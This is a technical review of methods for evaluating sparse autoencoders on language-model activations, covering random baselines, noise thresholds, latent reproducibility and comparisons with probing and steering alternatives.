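- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder weights are random and fixed, so chance determines which patterns each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
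- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, directions can move a limited distance. After each training step, the procedure pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity to its starting point has dropped below 0.8.

The abstract of *Sanity Checks* reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 to the trained SAEs' 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 to 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 to 0.72 on RAVEL, which measures causal editing. However, the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 show that the probing and editing scores come from different baselines.

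| | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

(This Frozen Decoder draws its random directions to match the covariance of real activations, which improved its reconstruction and probing scores over those of the uniformly random directions described earlier.)

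The Frozen Decoder comes close on probing but does much worse on editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse. The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a perpendicular component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.02, so a feature is usually almost perpendicular to a latent's random start. The latent could therefore learn to match that feature with a cosine of about 0.6 and still count as near its start.

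*Sanity Checks* calculates that a random start has almost no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature. That is correct, but a cosine of 0.6 may be enough for a successful edit. The results under tighter limits support this interpretation:

| Minimum cosine to the start | Largest new component | Explained variance | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
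| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (uniformly random, frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |

RAVEL scores fall as the SAE is allowed to learn less, so they partly reflect learned directions. But the scores barely change between a limit of 0.8 and full training, even though explained variance rises from 0.785 to 0.852.

The claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is also stronger than the paper's statistical tests support. The detailed tests cover BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with three seeds each. The fully trained SAE was significantly better than the baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. On the second Gemma layer and the Llama layer, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, about the score of an edit that transfers everything or nothing, so editing could reveal little difference on those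 layers.

Chanin ran two related checks on a Gemma Scope SAE. One shuffled the decoder directions, so each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The other replaced both the encoder and the decoder with random weights and matched the original L0.

| | Sparse probing, five latents | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | SCR, 10 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
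| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random SAE | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder directions had no effect on probing or automated interpretability, because neither metric uses the decoder. The fully random SAE did worse on every metric in the table, but it still scored 0.744 on probing. Without this baseline, a reader might take 0.744 as a sign of real learning.

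*Sanity Checks* also tests the SAEs themselves on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, an average of 20 of them active at a time. The SAEs have 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When some features were much rarer than others, all four architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

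The high explained variance is less surprising given how often those features occur. With the probabilities in this experiment, the most frequent 7 to 9 percent of features account for 50 to 59 percent of all activity. But uneven frequencies don't fully explain the gap between explained variance and feature recovery. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200 and still explained about 67 percent of the variance. BatchTopK's L0 matched the true value, so a correct L0 is not enough for an SAE to find the right latents.

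*Sanity Checks* presents its findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs. That seems right for the frozen baselines, which show that good probing and interpretability scores don't require learned directions. Their encoders or decoders are still trained, so some of their success is real. The synthetic result is evidence against the SAEs, because three common designs failed to find features that the data contained. But this result applies to very crowded data with independent features. TopK's advantage there did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen baselines also scored close to the trained SAE.

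### SAEBench without SCR and TPP

Several of Karvonen and colleagues' conclusions relied partly on the two metrics that Chanin advises against. Most have other support.

| Conclusion | Evidence from SCR or TPP | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts best | SCR and TPP | Absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing |
| ReLU SAEs separate concepts worst | SCR and TPP | Absorption and RAVEL |
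| Edits work best at an L0 above 400 | TPP | RAVEL |
| Some scores peak at a moderate L0 | SCR | Sparse probing |
| Wider SAEs separate concepts less well | SCR, and TPP for Gemma Scope | Absorption |
| Matryoshka SAEs remove concepts better as they get wider | SCR | None |

Matryoshka SAEs' lead is the best supported of these findings, although the evidence from sparse probing is weak because small differences on that metric are unreliable. The preference for an L0 above 400 now depends on RAVEL alone, and reconstruction error also affects RAVEL scores. The peak at moderate L0 is now even more doubtful. SAEBench's odd finding that SAEs for a random model score higher on TPP than SAEs for a trained model looks like another sign that TPP is a poor metric.

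The broader finding that scores move in different directions with L0 doesn't need SCR or TPP, because automated interpretability and RAVEL already show it.

### Doubts about the absorption metric

Without SCR and TPP, the argument depends more on absorption, which Chanin did not audit. SAEBench's absorption metric measures how much each latent contributes along a concept's direction, and researchers have tested it almost entirely on first-letter tasks. An older version instead measures whether the model's answer depends on the latent that takes over from the main one.

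Jakub Dvořák's self-published *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* compared the two approaches on whether a word is capitalised. On 130 words, a version of the SAEBench approach found absorption in 12 percent, compared with 3 percent for a random direction. The older approach found none in 727 words on Gemma 2 2B and none in 273 on Gemma 2 9B. The larger model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91 percent of the time, and the older approach detected some absorption of first letters at the same layer, so neither an incapable model nor a broken test explains the zeros.

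This is minor evidence because it covers one well-sampled property and one family of SAEs, and the 12 percent is only slightly above what a random direction might produce. The approaches also measure different things, so a latent could take over part of a concept's direction without the model using that latent for its answer. Dvořák reproduced SAEBench's trend on first letters, with absorption falling from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445, which gives the trend some independent support, at least for spelling.

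### Latents that depend on the random seed

None of these metrics measures whether a second training run would find the same latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents were shared between runs. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity, so L0 doesn't determine how reproducible the latents are.

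*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a higher figure: across 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs on average. A latent counted as reappearing if some latent in the other run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Most latents reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. The studies used different models, layers and widths, so neither figure is a general rate.

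Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing random sets of stable latents did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing random sets of unstable ones. They made the unstable sets four times as large to allow for those latents' lower activity. This result and Delisle and Tan's finding that the most harmful latents to ablate in GPT-2 SAEs rarely recur can both be true, because Delisle and Tan looked at the 50 most extreme latents, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of large random groups.

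Unstable latents are not simply noise, because those from one run lie largely in the same part of activation space as those from another. This suggests that the runs divide the same content differently. Suppose a model's activations are spread evenly around a circle. One SAE might have latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both reconstruct the circle equally well, but each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the other SAE, and the resulting cosine similarity of 0.5 is too low to count as a match.

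More training data makes latents more reproducible, but the usual scores hardly register the improvement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one, separately by encoder and by decoder directions. A strict match requires both pairings to agree and both cosines to be above 0.7. On Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

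| Training tokens | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Over the same range, reconstruction and sparse probing scores stayed close to their values at 500 million tokens. TPP hardly changed, and SCR rose and fell without a clear trend. In one ReLU SAE, automated interpretability was 0.703 after 5 million tokens and 0.712 after 500 million, a smaller difference than Chanin considers reliable. Two SAEs that share few latents could therefore get nearly the same scores.

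These percentages are not directly comparable with those from studies of random seeds, because Ghosh and colleagues compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data. In two of their three printed examples, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely by chance and suggests that the runs began from the same random weights. If so, SAEs with different starting weights might match even less.

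They also prove that training on part of the data eventually gives the same latents as training on all of it, if training finds the best solution and only one set of latents is best. The circle violates the second condition, so in such cases more data would not make the runs agree.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* uses random dictionaries as a baseline for comparing decoders. Among thousands of random directions, the closest one to a given latent will have a cosine above zero, so some apparent agreement is due to chance. In short training runs, reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5 percent of this baseline. Longer training increased the agreement between decoders, but agreement on when the latents fire lagged behind.

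## What a multi-metric benchmark should report

A benchmark that compares SAEs needs several scores, because no available metric measures both causal and grounding quality. It also needs settings and baselines that make the scores comparable. Researchers have published recommendations for some of these, and the evidence on L0, noise and baselines suggests the others.

| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
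| Scores at several L0 levels, with designs compared at the same L0 | Published |
| Reconstruction error and the increase in the model's loss | Published |
| An overall score for causal edits | Published |
| The intended effect, the side effects and the strength of each edit | Inferred |
| Precision and recall for labelled concepts, with a chance level | Inferred |
| A random SAE and a supervised method on the same tests | Partly published |
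| Variation between repeated evaluations | Published |
| Variation between training runs | Inferred |

### The reasons for each item

Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200. That range is probably too narrow for causal tests, since RAVEL scores are highest above 400, so adding a level above 400 would be useful. When an SAE's L0 differs from the chosen value, an evaluator can interpolate between the scores at the levels on either side. If a design scores 0.60 at an L0 of 70 and 0.64 at 90, linear interpolation gives 0.62 at 80, which can be compared with the score of a TopK SAE at k = 80. The SAEs being compared should also have the same width, layer and training data.

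Chanin includes reconstruction among the metrics to report by default, partly because it is so stable. For four very different SAEs, Chanin compared the spread of scores between SAEs with the fluctuations during a single training run. The ratio was 14 for mean squared error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL disentanglement and 1.8 for automated interpretability. But SAEs with equal error can differ in what they reconstruct, so reconstruction works better as a check than as the main basis for ranking.

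An overall score for causal edits can hide what kind of edit an SAE supports. An SAE with a RAVEL cause score of 0.9 and an isolation score of 0.5 gets 0.7 overall, as does one with the scores reversed. The first changes the intended attribute reliably but damages others. The second is less reliable but does less damage. Chanin advises against using the separate scores because they varied at least as much during a single training run as between the four very different SAEs. A reasonable compromise is to rank SAEs by the overall score and report the two parts as averages over several evaluations. A steering test should also report the intervention strength. That strength should be chosen on different prompts from those used for scoring, because the best of several strengths will otherwise look good partly by luck.

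Precision and recall matter because sparse probing is a poor measure of when a latent fires. On Chanin's synthetic data, 16-latent probing scores for single features correlated at −0.22 with the F1 score for the latents' firing and at +0.49 with how well the latents' directions matched the features' directions.

F1 itself depends on how common a concept is. Suppose a latent fires on 80 percent of the texts that contain a concept and 5 percent of those that don't. If 1,000 of 10,000 texts contain the concept, the latent has 800 true positives, 200 misses and 450 false positives, for an F1 of 0.71. If only 100 texts contain it, the figures are 80, 20 and 495, and F1 falls to 0.24, although the latent behaves in the same way. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a calibrated F1 that corrects for this. It multiplies the false positives by

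(1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

where π is the concept's actual frequency and π₀ is a reference frequency that is the same for every concept. With π = 0.01 and π₀ = 0.1, the factor is 0.091. The 495 false positives then count as 45, and F1 is 0.71 again. For the chance level, a benchmark can use an untrained SAE of the same width, as Klotz and colleagues did.

A benchmark should report baselines so that readers can interpret its scores. On RAVEL, an edit that transfers everything or nothing scores about 0.5, and Karvonen and colleagues report 0.87 for a supervised method that learns directions for the attributes. An SAE that scores 0.70 is therefore a little over halfway between a useless edit and the supervised method. They also include PCA in all their charts to show what a dense code can achieve, since it reconstructs perfectly but uses about as many components as the activation has dimensions.

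Finally, scores vary both between evaluations of one SAE and between training runs of one design. A benchmark can measure both at once by training each design several times and evaluating each run once with a new seed. Suppose training adds a standard deviation of 0.006 to a score and evaluation adds 0.001. The average of three runs with one evaluation each has a standard deviation of √((0.006² + 0.001²)/3), or about 0.0035. Averaging three evaluations of a single run gives about 0.0060, because repeated evaluation does not reduce the variation from training.

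Meeting the full standard takes a lot of compute but is feasible. Two designs at four L0 levels, with three training runs each, require 24 SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues report that their whole suite takes about 110 minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card, or 44 hours for all 24. Training takes longer. Chanin's shorter runs, of 300 million tokens, took about three hours each on a much faster data-centre card, so 24 would take about 72 hours.

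### Two SAEs at the same L0

Suppose SAEs A and B have the same width, L0 and training data, and an evaluator runs each test once. The scores below are invented, but the thresholds come from Chanin's repeated evaluations of one Gemma Scope SAE.

| Metric | A | B | Difference | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
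| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.083 |

B is ahead of A on all three metrics, but only the RAVEL difference is larger than evaluation noise would explain. The TPP difference is the largest of the three, with B scoring 60 percent higher, but it is within the noise.

Even the RAVEL result depends on which SAE the noise estimate comes from. The thresholds in the table come from an SAE with about 65,000 latents. For one with about 16,000, Chanin's figures give thresholds of about 0.004 for sae-probes and 0.012 for RAVEL, and only the probing difference would be reliable. When differences are this close to the threshold, A and B themselves need to be evaluated repeatedly.

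B's lead on RAVEL is also small in practical terms. It is less than 3 percent of the gap between 0.5, the score of a useless edit, and 0.87, the supervised method's score.

The evaluator must then check whether the lead survives retraining. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs with three seeds each, two seeds agreed on the best design for RAVEL disentanglement and the third favoured another. (For sae-probes with five latents, all three agreed.) Suppose two more training runs of A score 0.699 and 0.712, and two more of B score 0.703 and 0.709. The averages are now 0.706 and 0.709. The standard deviation between runs is about 0.0065 for each design, so with three runs each the minimum reliable difference is

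2.78 × 0.0065 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.015

The remaining difference of 0.004 is well below that. The evaluator can say that this copy of B probably edits attributes slightly better than this copy of A, but not that B's design is better.

Testing many metrics also makes false positives more likely. If an evaluator compares two equally good SAEs on 34 scores, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an average of about 1.7 differences will look reliable by chance. The evaluator should therefore choose the main metrics before seeing the results.

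### Whether to combine the scores

Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining the metrics into a single score. Users have different priorities, the metrics differ in scale and noise, and any choice of weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. In the invented comparison, the plain average of the three scores is 0.533 for A and 0.557 for B, but 78 percent of that gap comes from TPP, the least reliable metric.

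The ranking can also depend on how the metrics are weighted. Suppose one SAE scores 0.80 on probing and 0.60 on editing, and another scores 0.76 and 0.70. With equal weights, the second wins by 0.73 to 0.70. If probing gets 80 percent of the weight, the first wins by 0.760 to 0.748.

A single score still has practical value. A team releasing one SAE has to choose it somehow, and a developer comparing dozens of training settings needs a target. If nobody states each metric's weight, people will weigh the metrics informally, which is no less arbitrary and harder to check.

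A combined score works best when its parts have the same scale and a user needs all of them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) combines its three ratings of steered text with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. This makes sense because fluent text without the intended concept is a failed attempt at steering. But not every SAEBench user needs all of its metrics. Someone who wants latents that are easy to describe may not care whether editing those latents can change which country the model associates with a city.

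A benchmark should report each metric's score separately and combine the scores only for a stated use, with weights chosen in advance. It should also check whether reasonable changes to the weights alter the ranking. If one SAE is reliably better on some metrics and no worse on the others, choosing it doesn't require weights.

### Testing SAEs against simpler methods

Researchers disagree about which evidence should come first. Karvonen and colleagues favour a profile of metrics, and they keep tests on which simpler methods beat SAEs so that the profile covers diverse criteria. Others would first test whether an SAE beats a simple alternative on a practical task, because an SAE could improve on every metric in a profile without becoming useful for anything.

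In a 2025 case study of sparse probing, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAE classifiers, which used 16 or 128 latents, with alternatives such as logistic regression, which used the model's activations directly. The two lead researchers write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they expected SAEs to help where ordinary classifiers struggle. They tested both kinds of classifier on 113 datasets with very little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data from a different source.

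They measured what SAEs would add to a practitioner's toolkit. For each dataset, they chose the best ordinary method on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, then repeated the choice with SAE classifiers among the options. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.88 on validation data and 0.86 on test data. If an SAE classifier gets 0.89 and 0.85, the practitioner will choose it and lose 0.01 of test AUC. This design prevents researchers from crediting SAEs with test wins that the validation data didn't predict. In all four difficult settings, adding SAEs gave no advantage.

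When Subhash and Josh combined latents across all the tokens of a text, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent, but the ordinary methods still used only the last token. Against a classifier that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7 percent. SAEs also helped them find faults in datasets, such as ungrammatical sentences labeled "grammatical". Logistic regression could find the same faults, although existing tools for browsing latents made the work easier with SAEs.

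A commenter on the post objects that even a perfect SAE might do worse than an ordinary classifier on this test. The study used the same layer for every task, and the model might not represent the relevant concept as a direction at that layer. An ordinary classifier could still combine hundreds of weak clues, while the SAE classifier is limited to a few latents. The objection is a good reason not to use the result to judge how well SAEs discover unknown features. It matters less to someone who wants a classifier, because they need the most accurate one regardless of why it performs best.

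Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with other methods for detecting concepts and steering, and found that SAEs were not competitive on either task. Their concepts were the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For steering, prompting worked best, followed by finetuning. For detection, one of the best methods was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it.

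The methods in this comparison use different information. Difference-in-means learns from labelled examples of each concept (144 in the main experiments), whereas an SAE latent comes with a description written by a language model. If the description is wrong, the SAE fails even if another of its latents would have worked. The comparison realistically tests SAEs with their published descriptions, but it may underestimate the latents themselves.

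Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published a report of negative results in 2025. According to Chanin, the team's findings on a safety-relevant probing task agreed with those of the other two studies. The team announced in the report's title that it was deprioritizing SAE research.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to *AxBench* in 2026 by replacing the published descriptions with human labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fires and used the calibrated F1 to score how well that share predicted each tag. They also required some evidence that the latent affects the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They tried 20 steering strengths for each pair, choosing the strength on one set of instructions and scoring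 it on another.

In one example, a model steered with the "alcohol" latent was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking, which scored 1.5 out of 2. With tags from several forums, the average steering score came close to the *AxBench* result for LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes little compute, but prompting still did better.

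The reply shows that poor descriptions and poor choices of latent held SAEs back, but its comparison with LoRA is weak. The LoRA score comes from *AxBench*'s own concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags, which were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, so easier tags can't explain the whole improvement. Keeping only the 50 best matches also favours the SAE, although a user who can choose latents would do the same. The method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

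These studies test whether SAEs are useful, not whether L0 predicts which SAE is more useful. SAEs could beat or lose to prompting at every L0, whether or not L0 predicted which SAE was best. Two of the studies do contain some relevant evidence. Subhash and Josh found that newer designs, which reconstruct better at a fixed sparsity, were not significantly better at probing. That counts against the sparsity-fidelity curve as a guide to usefulness. Jørgensen and Hansen found little difference in steering between SAEs with an L0 of about 10 and denser ones at the same layers.

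They contrast this result with *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, but the two findings are compatible. The earlier paper found that interpretability predicted steering most strongly at low L0, which doesn't imply that low-L0 SAEs steer better.

### Starting from planted features

Tests with planted features measure whether an SAE recovered those features, regardless of what the SAE is for. They are also the only way to check a metric against a known answer. For example, Chanin found that sparse probing with 16 latents was over 99 percent accurate for almost every synthetic SAE, although the average cosine similarity between their latents and the planted features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On real activations, nobody could tell whether such uniformly high scores meant that all the SAEs were excellent or that the test was too easy.

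However, the answer depends on how researchers build the synthetic data. Probing should not reward SAEs for features they were too narrow to learn. In the main dataset, Chanin's probing scores for such features correlated at only 0.23 with SAE quality, across a set that included deliberately degraded SAEs and a perfect one. When features fired one and a half times as often, the correlation was 0.73. Nobody knows which dataset is closer to a language model.

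Planted features are therefore better for testing metrics than for choosing an SAE for a real model. A metric that fails to recognise good SAEs when the answer is known should be left out of the profile, but a metric that passes this test may still fail on a real model. When choosing between SAEs, researchers should start with the profile at matched L0, because it can show which property differs. To claim that SAEs are the right tool for a task, they also need the comparison with simple methods, however good the profile looks.
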